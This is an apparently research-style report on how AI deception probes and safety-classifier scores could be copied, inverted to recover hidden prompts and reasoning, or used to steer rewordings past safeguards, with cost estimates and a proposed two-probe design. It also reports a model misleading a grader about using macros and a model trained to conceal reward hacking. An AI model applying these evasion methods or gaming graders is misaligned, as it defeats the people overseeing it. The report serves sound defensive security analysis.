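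A monitor is easier to copy when the base model's weights are public. Suppose a company hosts Llama, sells access to it, and returns scores from a private deception probe. A deployer can download Llama, run its own conversations through it, and pair each activation with the score the company returned. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, attacked nearly the same arrangement, a private linear classifier on top of BERT, a public language model. They pointed out that the attacker has to know the activations but doesn't have to choose them. With the 768-wide version of BERT, 1,536 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original 100% of the time. Ordinary sentences worked well as queries, so the owner would have struggled to distinguish the attack from normal use.

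For a width of 8,192, the attacker must find 8,193 unknowns. If the company returns one score per conversation, the attacker needs 8,193 conversations, which cost $82 at a cent each. The bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a day, so it would have enough in two hours without sending anything unusual. If the probe averages over tokens, the attacker averages the activations in the same way. If the company returns a score for every token, each 1,000-token document supplies 1,000 equations, so nine documents are enough and cost nine cents.

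Those are minimums, and Li and colleagues needed 16 times the minimum to recover the weights of small models. With the same margin, the attack on the probe would take about 131,000 conversations, or 132 documents with token scores, which would cost $1.32 in total.

The calculation also assumes that the probe is linear, that the attacker knows which layer it reads, and that the company doesn't round the scores. Hiding the layer gives almost no protection. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so an attacker can solve the equations once for each layer and keep the solution that best predicts scores they had set aside. This takes more computing but no more calls.

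A more elaborate probe is harder to copy. The equations for an attention probe aren't linear, so the attacker has to guess the weights and adjust them gradually until the predicted scores match. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters this way. With 11,125 queries, or five per parameter, their copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. At the same ratio, copying an attention probe with two lists of 8,192 weights would take about 82,000 scores, although the ratio may not hold for attention probes.

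Rounding helps somewhat more. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the attacker still did far better than with yes-or-no answers. An 8-bit score between 0 and 1 has steps of about 0.004, so its precision falls between two and three decimal places.

Many companies fine-tune a public model and keep the result private, so an attacker has only approximate activations. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues attacked classifiers whose underlying model had also been fine-tuned, agreement fell to 82% at best, and the method did poorly on the harder of their two tasks.

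### Training a copy on text and scores

An attacker who can't compute activations can instead save their conversations and the returned scores, then train a language model to predict the scores from the text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied a classifier of positive and negative film reviews this way. They sent it 67,349 sentences assembled from Wikipedia, for about $62, and their copy agreed with the original on 94.9% of real reviews. Agreement was still 92.8% when they sent random strings of words instead. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, agreement was 82.2% and the estimated cost was $388.

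Attackers can also approximate commercial safety filters from their visible behaviour. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) did this with the filters of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, spending less than $85 on API fees.

It's less clear how well a text classifier could copy a probe. Several researchers have compared probes with simple text classifiers that count words or short sequences of letters. The table gives the probe's AUROC minus the text classifier's.

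| What the probe detects | Probe's lead over a text classifier |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, with alarming words in the safe prompts too | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Harmful requests, second test set | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Sycophancy in Gemma-3-12B | 0.01 to 0.03 |

The figures for harmful requests come from Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026). The first test set pairs prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", so counting alarming words doesn't help much. The sycophancy figures come from *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026). McKenzie and colleagues also found that a classifier based on word statistics did significantly worse than their attention probe on new kinds of conversation. A serious attacker would use a language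 model trained on the probe's scores rather than word counts, so these gaps probably overstate how much worse a copy would perform than the probe.

Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle, because the score of a probe that reads activations from the model's private reasoning depends on text the deployer never receives. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a text classifier given only the prompt with probes that predict a model's decision to intervene. The probes did slightly better than the classifier before the model reasoned and much better afterwards. A reply usually contains some of the reasoning's conclusions, so an attacker who trained on replies as well as prompts might make up part of the difference.

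### Agreement on ordinary and unusual inputs

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a copy's accuracy, which is how often it gives the right answer, and its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong. A faithful copy of McKenzie and colleagues' probe would repeat the original's mistake of giving a high score to the food-delivery message that mentions an emergency exit, while an accurate copy would give that message a low score.

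A company that wants a cheap monitor for its own product needs an accurate copy, but an attacker looking for messages that the monitor misses needs a copy with high fidelity, meaning one that makes the same mistakes as the monitor.

A copy that closely matches the original on ordinary inputs may match it much less closely on unusual ones. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained classifiers of clothing photographs on the same labels, changing only the random choices made during training. The classifiers agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test images, 67.1% of images altered to fool a classifier and 60.2% of random noise. Krishna and colleagues found the same pattern when they copied a question-answering model. On a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with the original's answers, the copy scored 86.6 on real questions and 59.2 on nonsense questions of the kind it was trained on.

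High agreement is especially easy to achieve on a monitor's normal traffic. In the earlier example, the bank's probe raised 1,042 alarms in 100,000 conversations, so a "copy" that never raised an alarm would agree with it 99% of the time. An attacker needs a copy that matches the probe on disguised requests, which are rare in normal traffic and are probably where a trained copy is least reliable.

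Solving the equations avoids this problem. If the attacker has the right activations and finds the right weights, the copy matches the probe on every input, including unusual ones. An attacker can therefore copy the probes on a hosted model with public weights much more completely than those on a closed model, even if both providers return identical scores.

An attacker can also build a probe without copying an existing one. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four public base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, one trained on a stronger model's reasoning and one tuned to follow instructions. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC never fell by more than 0.015. An attacker could probably build an accurate probe for a company's private version of Llama by training it on the public version. Its mistakes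 would differ somewhat from those of the company's own probe, but nobody has measured how much.

### What alarms alone would allow

An alarm shows only which side of the threshold a score is on, so it gives an inequality instead of an equation. The attacker can make up for this by choosing inputs close to the threshold. An attacker needs roughly 1,000 answers at random positions to locate a threshold on a line to within one part in 1,000, but only 10 if they halve the remaining range each time.

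In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2019), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues used methods based on this principle to copy linear classifiers from yes-or-no answers. Most copies cost nine cents in queries at Amazon's prices. When the owner randomly changed some of the answers, the cost rose about 40 times, to $3.65, but this didn't prevent the attack.

Their attacker could send any list of numbers to the classifier. A deployer can only send text, which makes it harder to get an activation close to the threshold. But if the model's weights are public, the deployer can run a large collection of texts locally and send only those that score closest to the threshold on its current copy of the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues used a similar strategy and needed 827 queries on average to reach more than 99% agreement, about 20 times as many as when the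 classifier returned probabilities. At that ratio, copying a linear probe of width 8,192 would take around 165,000 calls and cost $1,650.

For a text classifier, the lack of scores may matter less. Krishna and colleagues' copy agreed with the film-review classifier 94.2% of the time when they trained it on labels alone, compared with 94.9% when they had probabilities. But both labels were common in that data. If 1% of the bank's conversations set off an alarm, each answer carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average. To get more information per call, an attacker would have to send many suspicious messages, which the provider might notice.

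### Whether a monitor has to stay secret

The provider would probably lose only a little of its investment in the probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report encouraging results from probes trained on one to ten examples of spam or dishonesty and hundreds or thousands of negative examples. They caution that spam is a simple concept and that subtler misbehaviour may be harder to detect. Testing a probe on long documents and disguised requests, as Google did, surely costs more than training it. The copy would have limited value to a rival because its weights work only with activations from the model it was trained on or a closely related one.

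Losing secrecy matters more. Tramèr and colleagues note that spam filters and fraud detectors depend on secrecy, because an adversary who learns how one works can often evade it.

Cryptographers apply a stricter standard and design ciphers to remain secure even when an enemy knows everything about them except the key. By that standard, a provider should assume that attackers have the probe, and should measure how many attacks it still catches. Otherwise the provider might trust a probe that works only because nobody has tried to beat it. Openness also helps honest users, who can find and report mistakes like the one about the emergency exit.

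But a probe's weights are its whole mechanism, so it has no separate key to keep secret. Current probes also make many mistakes against attackers who don't have a copy, as Google's did with requests disguised as stories. A monitor that catches careless attackers for a few months is still better than nothing, and providers would probably have no monitors if they used only those that stayed secure even when attackers knew everything about them.

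How long secrecy protects the monitor depends on whether the model's weights are public. If they are, an attacker could work out a linear probe from the bank's traffic within hours or days. If they aren't, the attacker would need tens of thousands of scores and would get an imperfect copy. Krishna and colleagues used about 67,300 queries for film reviews, which would cost $673 at a cent per call.

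Yao and colleagues suggest changing safety filters over time so that attackers have no fixed target. Doing this with probes could burden honest deployers more than attackers. After every change, the bank would have to set its thresholds again, and reading 2,995 conversations at three minutes each takes about 150 hours of staff time. The new probe might also share many of the old one's weaknesses if the provider trained it for the same purpose on similar data.

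A better approach is to run two probes. The provider can share scores from one with deployers, assuming that attackers will eventually copy it, and use the other only for its own investigations. The second probe should use different training data and preferably a different layer, so that a message written to get past the first is less likely to get past the second. The provider would also have to avoid reacting to the second probe in ways that customers could see, such as blocking a message immediately, because any visible reaction could show attackers that the probe had flagged the message.

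## Recovering hidden text from signals

Hidden reasoning makes a probe harder to copy because the attacker can't see the text that the scores depend on. But that dependence also means that someone who has the signal may be able to work out the text. Researchers have recovered prompts thousands of tokens long from raw activations, but they know much less about what can be recovered from scores.

### Why activations determine the prompt

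Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never produce the same activation in a transformer, even though it squeezes, rescales and mixes its numbers at every layer.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. Suppose a toy model has two weights, u and v, and gives one prompt the activation 2u and another the activation u + v. These are equal only when u = v. On a plot of all possible weight pairs, the pairs with u = v form a diagonal line, and a randomly chosen point has zero probability of landing on it.

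The same reasoning works for billions of weights. Transformers consist of smooth operations, so the distance between two prompts' activations is either zero for every possible set of weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like the line. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues could construct weights that give them different activations, which rules out the first case. Developers start training from random weights, which almost surely fall outside the zero-distance set. Each training step bends and stretches the space of possible weights but never flattens a whole region onto a set with no volume, so training doesn't make the two prompts' activations identical either.

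Even the last token's activation, a single list of numbers, almost surely identifies the whole prompt. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use, so the researchers also looked directly for different prompts that produce the same activation. They found none among about 5 billion pairs, and storing the weights at only 4 bits each didn't produce any.

An algorithm called SIPIT can recover a prompt from a model's activations. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so SIPIT can find the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The attacker runs each letter through the model and compares the result with the first activation. Only "a" matches. The attacker then compares "aa", "ab" and "ac" with the second activation, and only "ab" matches. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt takes at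 most 100 million comparisons.

SIPIT uses the model's weights to work out which tokens to try first, so it usually tries far fewer than the whole vocabulary. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it tried about 270 candidates per token. It recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes per prompt. At that rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take at least 15 hours. The attacker needs the weights and the activation of every token. Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to recover a prompt efficiently from the last activation alone.

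### How much text attackers have recovered

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, describe a method that, like SIPIT, needs the weights and works through the prompt token by token. But it first searches for any list of numbers that reproduces the target activation, then picks a real token close to that list. On ten-token prompts to GPT-2 Small, it recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. Most of the errors were common function words. An attacker who has never seen the prompt could also easily tell whether a reconstruction is right, because after a wrong token, the mismatch with the target activations grew until it was about ten billion times larger than in a correct reconstruction.

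SIPIT recovered every prompt in the same test and was 27 to 47 times faster. The slower method is mainly useful for showing where reconstruction goes wrong.

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports reconstructing long prompts from a model's activations. One of the attackers it considers is an outside safety auditor who receives activations to check a model and secretly keeps them. With the weights of Llama-3-8B and the activations from its middle layer, the researchers reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt with an F1 of 86.9, where F1 measures the overlap between the original and recovered tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. Many errors were near misses, such as "boyfriend" for "friend". They recovered none of the longest prompts to this model exactly, but with Qwen2.5-Coder they recovered 64% of one set of long coding prompts exactly.

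Replies and logits can also reveal a prompt, so the added risk from exposing activations depends on how much more they reveal. Dong and colleagues compared all three on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, using a 32-layer Llama-2 model.

| What the attacker used | F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reply | 75.9 | 16% |
| Logits | 75.2 | 25% |
| Activations, layer 2 | 88.2 | 53% |
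| Activations, layer 16 | 69.1 | 32% |
| Activations, layer 24 | 75.3 | 27% |
| Activations, layer 32 | 56.0 | 4% |

For short prompts, middle-layer activations recovered no more of the tokens than the reply did, although they gave more exact matches. The activations had a far larger advantage with long prompts. For a 384-token account of a family dispute, the reply-based method produced one sentence about coping with tension, while the activations yielded almost the whole account.

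The attacks on activations in that table all used the model's weights. To attack without the weights, Dong and colleagues trained a small translation model to turn activations into text, using about 9,500 of their own prompts and the resulting activations. On Llama-3.3-70B, this reached an F1 of 90.8 for long mental-health prompts but only 60.4 for coding prompts, which were less like the training text. They also attacked a medical version of Llama-3 using approximate weights, taken from a copy they had trained from the public model, but the best F1 was only 43.

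Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection if the provider returns raw activations, because any deployer can collect training examples from its own calls. An attacker holding someone else's activations could also run SIPIT without the weights, by sending candidate prompts to the same model through the API and checking which ones produce matching activations. If a language model ranked the candidates well enough to find each token in 100 tries, recovering a 1,000-token prompt would take 100,000 calls and cost $1,000 at a cent per call. None of these three studies tested this attack, and small differences between runs could interfere with matching, though Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT tolerates noise smaller than half the gap between the closest candidates' activations.

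### Whose secrets are at stake

Reconstructing text from a signal is a risk when the holder of the signal isn't supposed to have that text, or no longer has it. A bank, for example, gains nothing by reconstructing a prompt it wrote itself.

Suppose a client asks the bank to delete a conversation. The bank deletes the transcript but keeps the activations in a monitoring log, where they look like meaningless numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the same data-protection duties should apply to them as to the text. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a model's weights are not personal data, but that argument concerns text used in training, not activations computed from a client's message. Similarly, if the bank removed names from transcripts before sharing them, activations computed from the original text would still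 contain the names.

An outside monitoring firm is probably the most exposed point. Several banks might send it activations to avoid sharing their conversations, but anyone who got hold of its logs could recover text from those activations, as Dong and colleagues' auditor does. Sending only scores would greatly reduce this risk.

End users could be attackers as well as victims. If the bank's app passed activations on to its customers, a customer could try to recover the bank's confidential instructions to the agent, such as the largest refund it may offer without approval.

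The provider needs to protect two kinds of hidden text from the deployer: any instructions it adds to the prompt, and the model's reasoning. It could return activations only for tokens the deployer can already see. This would stop SIPIT from reconstructing the hidden text token by token, because SIPIT needs an activation for each token it recovers. But the visible tokens' activations still depend on the hidden text before them. A deployer could train a classifier on these activations to detect particular facts about the hidden text, even without recovering its wording.

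### What a few numbers reveal

The Apple experiment with pictures and one-word answers gives some evidence of how much information remains when a provider shares only a few numbers. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested three vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B, on computer-generated scenes of three to ten objects and on ordinary photographs. For each question, they compared the full activations with two much smaller sets of numbers.

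One set came from a tuned lens, which estimates the model's final logits from the activation after any layer. The researchers kept the estimates for "yes" and "no" after every layer, giving 66 to 82 numbers, depending on the model. The other set was the same number of the model's actual final logits. They also simulated an API that returned only the 20 highest logits. The table shows what classifiers could learn from each about the computer-generated scenes with LLaVA-7B.

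| What the classifier received | Colour of the object | Material | Size | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation, best layer | 81% | 80% | 85% | 0.7 |
| "Yes" and "no" after every layer | 68% | 63% | 76% | 1.2 |
| As many final logits | 79% | 71% | 77% | 1.2 |
| The 20 highest final logits | 56% | 60% | 71% | 1.5 |
| Final "yes" and "no" only | 14% | 52% | 55% | 1.8 |
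| *Guessing* | *12%* | *50%* | *50%* | *2.0* |

The final logits revealed at least as much about the object as the tuned lens did, even though the lens requires access to the model's internals. Some of this is unsurprising, because a question about a blue sphere already mentions the colour. But about 20 logits were enough to recover, with high accuracy, details that the question didn't mention, provided that the same logits were available for every picture. The simulated API revealed less because the top 20 logits change from picture to picture.

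The researchers tested whether they could detect a person in a photograph when the question was about something else. They were right 93% to 94% of the time using the full activation and 58% to 62% of the time using the top 20 logits, compared with 50% for guessing. On two of the tasks with computer-generated scenes, classifiers beat guessing after training on as few as 100 queries and improved little after about 5,000, which would cost $50 at a cent per call.

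The tuned-lens numbers are the closest in this experiment to fixed probe scores, because each measures the activation along a direction that someone else chose. The lens was built to predict the answer, but its outputs also carried information about size, material and the rest of the scene. Twenty deception scores would probably carry some unrelated information too, though it is hard to guess how much from an experiment on one-word answers about pictures.

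Scores for individual hidden tokens could reveal more than that. Suppose a company hosts a public model behind secret instructions and returns an 8-bit score for every token, including the secret ones. An attacker who has worked out the probe's weights can calculate the score each candidate token would receive. If scores were spread evenly over their 256 values, one score would cut 100,000 candidates to about 390. A language model could then rank the remaining candidates by how well they fit the sentence. Even GPT-2 had a perplexity of only 21 in the weight-recovery experiment described earlier, which means its uncertainty about each token was, on average, equivalent to a choice among 21 equally likely tokens.

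Real deception scores would bunch together, so one score would narrow the list of candidates much less than this. Errors would also build up as the attacker went on. Twenty different scores per token would make up for a lot of that. With a closed model, the attacker couldn't calculate the candidates' scores and would have to train a translation model on scores instead of activations, which could work badly.

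### What text descriptions can disclose

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text, sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word. If that context includes a provider's secret instructions, a deployer could read parts of them without any decoding. The researchers limited each description to fewer than 500 tokens, so a single description can't reproduce a long context in full, but a deployer could collect descriptions from many positions.

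Descriptions can also disclose conclusions that the text never states. The autoencoders' descriptions included users' gender and occupation when these could be inferred from the conversation. In one test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to a Russian speaker well before the reply, and before the message mentioned vodka. Faulty training data had caused the Russian reply: someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in other languages. A bank that stored such descriptions could end up with a file of guesses, some of them wrong, about its clients' nationality.

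The strongest evidence of unspoken content comes from safety tests. In one, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity to blackmail him. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

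To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and had a grader look for references to being evaluated. They found such references in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. They found them in 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* gives Anthropic's figures as 26% of problems on one coding benchmark and under 1% of real conversations on Claude's website.

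Nobody can check these descriptions against what the model represents, so the researchers tested how the rate responded to changes in the prompts and activations. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations. The rate rose when they added to the activations a direction associated with being tested, and fell when they subtracted that direction. These results support using the method to compare situations, but a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

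Descriptions of a model's activations could help a bank check, before launch, whether its agent behaved well only because it recognised the test. But they can also reveal a provider's secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to conceal this. The training documents included a made-up Oxford study of those flaws. Some descriptions named the study, even though the autoencoder that produced them hadn't been trained on the documents. A competitor could use descriptions in the same way to learn what a provider had trained its model on.

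Each description takes about 500 tokens to generate, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take about 500,000 tokens. The attacker also can't easily produce descriptions from raw activations, because training the autoencoder requires copies of the model. For a closed model, the provider therefore controls which descriptions exist.

### Withheld reasoning as a precedent

Providers have already had to decide whether to show customers something that helps with oversight but also gives away valuable information. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, describes two reasons OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning models.

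OpenAI's better-known reason for hiding its models' reasoning from customers is that rivals can train on it. The other reason is safety. If customers could read the reasoning, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to make it presentable, and the model might learn to leave out bad intentions while still acting on them. Without that training, the reasoning stays useful for monitoring but may contain material the company doesn't want to publish.

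Deployers cannot check whether a summary of the reasoning they pay for is accurate. If a summary left out an agent's decision to skip a test, the software firm using the agent would have nothing to compare it with. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, a June 2025 post, argues that companies using AI for critical work should be able to get the full reasoning. Providers have since become less open. The post described Anthropic as the most open of the large American companies because it showed Claude's full reasoning, which Anthropic no longer does.

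How much deployers have lost is debatable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from an industry body, presents written reasoning as a way to see into otherwise opaque systems. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns that this reasoning often differs from the process that produced the answer. The autoencoder results support the warning. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against using macros in its code, then added a line saying it hadn't used any. The autoencoder described the line as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's written output didn't mention this. Activation signals might therefore tell a deployer things that even the full reasoning would not.

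Some signals would reveal reasoning that the provider has chosen to withhold. Raw activations for the reasoning tokens would let a deployer recover something close to the text. The deployer could paste reasoning from open models into ordinary prompts, collect the resulting activations, and train a model to translate activations into text. This training data would not perfectly match the hidden reasoning, which has the provider's special formatting. Descriptions of the same tokens would be a new kind of reasoning summary, less reliable than the original but perhaps more revealing.

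Deployer-supplied probes would allow a slower version of the same attack. A deployer could train a probe to detect whether a text mentions something specific, such as a particular method of solving an equation, and run it over the hidden reasoning. The deployer would learn one thing about the contents from each probe, and with enough probes could reconstruct the activations.

By contrast, a single fixed score for the whole of the reasoning can show that something in the hidden text resembled deception while revealing almost nothing else about it. The bank would then recover part of the oversight it lost when providers stopped showing the reasoning. A score for every reasoning token wouldn't help staff find the suspicious passage, because they can't read the text.

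## How a visible score could help someone get round safeguards

A bank would use a deception score to find replies its staff should read, but someone rewording a forbidden request could use a score to see whether the latest wording came closer to getting through than the last. They can't learn this from a refusal, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt look the same.

### Graded and yes-or-no feedback

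A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. If the lock gives no feedback until all four digits are right, a thief may have to try every combination. If it clicks when each digit is right, the thief can find the digits one at a time, in at most ten tries each, or 40 in total. With six digits, the maximum rises to a million tries without the clicks but only 60 with them.

A probe score is a single number, so a closer comparison is a four-digit lock that shows how many digits are right but not which ones. A thief can change one digit at a time and watch the count. After the first try, each digit takes at most nine more, so 37 tries are enough, and the single number can be as useful to the thief as four separate clicks.

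The effect of changing a word in a request depends on the rest of the message, which makes the score harder to use as a guide. The score also measures only part of what an attacker needs. A question about the weather would score well but be useless to an attacker, who needs wording that keeps the harmful request and that the model will still answer. Even so, Kramár and colleagues report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence, and other research has found that determined optimisation can evade activation monitors.

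The number of attempts a score saves depends on how strong the safeguard is. If each attempt has an independent chance q of getting through, a person with only yes-or-no feedback needs 1/q attempts on average. Google's selected probe missed 42% of the attack requests disguised as stories. At that rate the average is 2.4 attempts, and a score could save at most 1.4 of them. Against a safeguard that missed one attempt in 10,000, the average would be 10,000 attempts, and a score might save nearly all of them. So a provider that uses today's probes to test the effect of releasing scores could badly underestimate how much scores would help someone get round a better probe.

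### What makes a signal useful to an attacker

An attacker can learn from a small improvement in wording only if the score is fine enough to show it. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes four severity levels, from safe to high, and most small changes would leave a message at the same level. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide to its content-rating model, describes scores between 0 and 1, and one sample score has 16 decimal places. Google says its scores are rounded to one decimal place, but its sample responses contain figures such as 0.95422274. If real responses look like the samples, they carry far more information than rounded scores would. Providers can round or delay their scores, or limit how many each deployer gets.

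If a provider returns a score before it acts on a request, someone can test a wording without asking for an answer. OpenAI already lets customers get text rated without generating a reply. With activation signals, a provider could instead decide whether to block the request first, and return no score if it refuses. But if the same probe were used for both scoring and blocking, the scores on permitted requests would still show how close each one came to the blocking threshold.

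The risk also depends on which property the score measures. A hospital might want a score for hallucination, meaning made-up facts, so that pharmacists can check a doubtful dose. Someone who wanted help with malware would learn very little from that score about why the provider had refused, but they would learn a lot from a score for malicious requests.

Failed attempts can also lead to penalties. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, when an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests to GPT-5 or a later model, OpenAI first returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI may also close an account permanently for repeated misuse.

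If each failed attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of getting the account closed, a person who fails 40 times has a 96% chance of keeping the account (0.999⁴⁰), while a person who fails 10,000 times has a chance of about one in 22,000. A graded score would reduce the number of failures, which would also make account reviews less effective.

A provider can penalize blocked requests only where few of them come from honest customers. Anthropic charges for requests it refuses before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives. It doesn't charge for these refusals in cybersecurity, where it notes that harmless work can trigger them.

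### What refusals already reveal

Attackers already get some feedback, so the risk of a visible score depends on how much information it would add. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a request to Claude can fail: a safety classifier stops it, the API rejects the input with an error code, or the model itself declines in ordinary text. The customer can tell these apart. When a classifier is responsible, the refusal may name one of five categories or none. Including the case where no classifier is triggered, that makes seven outcomes, or at most 2.8 bits of information. A classifier can also stop a reply partway through, which gives the customer a rough idea of what triggered it.

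Microsoft reports whether it has detected a prompt attack, its term for a user's attempt to get round the model's rules. Customers can choose to receive this report without blocking the request, so they can already buy a yes-or-no signal about misuse.

OpenAI sometimes reveals less. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its safeguards look for suspicious activity in a customer's traffic and may suspend access once that activity passes certain thresholds. A single suspicious request may therefore get no visible reaction. If OpenAI has agreed not to retain a customer's data, it also checks individual requests and may return an error, presumably because it can't go back over old traffic.

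As these examples suggest, a visible score would be a modest help against a weak safeguard, but it would help much more against one that refuses almost every attempt. If 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts fail, the person can nearly always predict the answer, so each one gives them only about 0.0015 bits of information on average. A score that changes from one attempt to the next gives them new information each time, even when the attempt is refused.

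Security organisations generally recommend withholding such numbers. MITRE's *Discover AI Model Outputs*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, warns that adversaries may use class scores to find a model's weaknesses when API responses or logs include scores the end user doesn't need. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide from a software-security foundation, recommends obscuring a model's confidence because many attacks rely on detailed output. It makes an exception where the attacker can use the same model or a similar one, so hiding scores helps less when the model's weights are public.

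End users could also learn more from a deployer's reactions if the deployer received scores instead of alarms. If the bank's agent asked for identification when the score rose above 0.5 and brought in a member of staff when it rose above 0.8, a fraudster could tell which of three bands each message fell into, compared with only two bands under a single threshold.

### What providers grade today

The table compares what some providers tell deployers about possibly harmful content.

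| Check | Who decides what to do about a result | What the deployer receives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, moderation in 13 categories | Deployer | A yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category |
| Google, adjustable filters for four kinds of harm | Deployer | Scores and levels for probability and severity |
| Microsoft, hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm | Deployer | One of four severity levels for each |
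| Microsoft, prompt attacks | Deployer | Yes or no |
| Google, fixed filters | Google | A reason code |
| Anthropic, safety classifiers | Anthropic | A refusal, usually with a category |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity checks | OpenAI | An error code |

Deployers get graded results only for checks they control, and most of those checks cover content that one business might accept and another might not. Google's example is a video game whose developer may want to allow more dialogue that the filter rates as dangerous. But Google always blocks content that endangers children, and developers can't adjust this. Companies may limit graded results in this way because customers have little use for a score they can't act on. The companies don't give security as the reason.

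Google limits who gets scores, even for adjustable filters. By default, the filters are off and return no scores in Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google offers only some deployers a setting that returns scores without blocking anything.

Some of the categories overlap with misuse. OpenAI's moderation scores cover instructions for illegal acts, and Google's filters have a category for dangerous content, so a request that a provider's own safeguard would block may also score highly in these categories. But OpenAI produces its scores with a separate moderation model, so they are only indirect evidence about the classifiers that can lead to a customer losing access.

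Google doesn't update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, so a deployer's thresholds and anything an attacker has learned about the filter stay valid for as long as the deployer uses that model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that deployers who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate.

### Separating oversight from safeguards

A provider could apply the same division to activation signals. When the model answers one of the bank's clients, two probes would read its activations. One would estimate whether the reply is deceptive, and the bank would see that score. The other would estimate whether the client is asking for help with something like a cyberattack, and only the provider would see that score. If the second score passed the provider's threshold, the provider would return a refusal without a deception score. The bank could set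 its own thresholds for deception without learning directly how close any request had come to a refusal.

Even vetted outsiders don't automatically see a safeguard's results. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort the access a company can give outside evaluators into three levels. They put seeing a safety classifier's responses in the middle level and inspecting the classifier itself in the deepest. They warn that what evaluators learn about a classifier's weaknesses could help adversaries if it leaked; ordinary customers are vetted much less than evaluators.

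Running a second probe would cost the provider very little, though training and testing it would cost more. But honest deployers whose work resembles misuse would probably be affected most. If the provider blocked every flagged request, a security firm that asked 1,000 innocent questions a day would have about 67 of them blocked, given the 6.7% false-alarm rate of Google's probe. If the firm could see the scores, it could separate borderline cases from obvious ones and adjust its instructions to the model.

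Without scores, the firm has to guess. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises customers with a permitted request to try again with a narrower scope and a defensive purpose. Customers whose clearly harmless requests keep failing can contact support and quote the request ID.

The bank would also lose a chance to spot fraudsters among its own clients. A provider can partly make up for this by telling the bank which end user caused the trouble, without revealing any score. OpenAI lets deployers attach a code to each request that identifies the end user, and can then block that person instead of the whole organisation. This is harsh on anyone the classifier wrongly flags, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual code.

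Separation works less well when the two probes' scores rise and fall together, which can happen because both are computed from the same activations. It can happen even when the probes' directions are perpendicular. For example, suppose a toy model has a width of 2, the deception probe has weights (1, 0) and the misuse probe has weights (0, 1). If the activations in real traffic are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), both probes return 1, 2 and 3, so anyone who sees one score knows the other.

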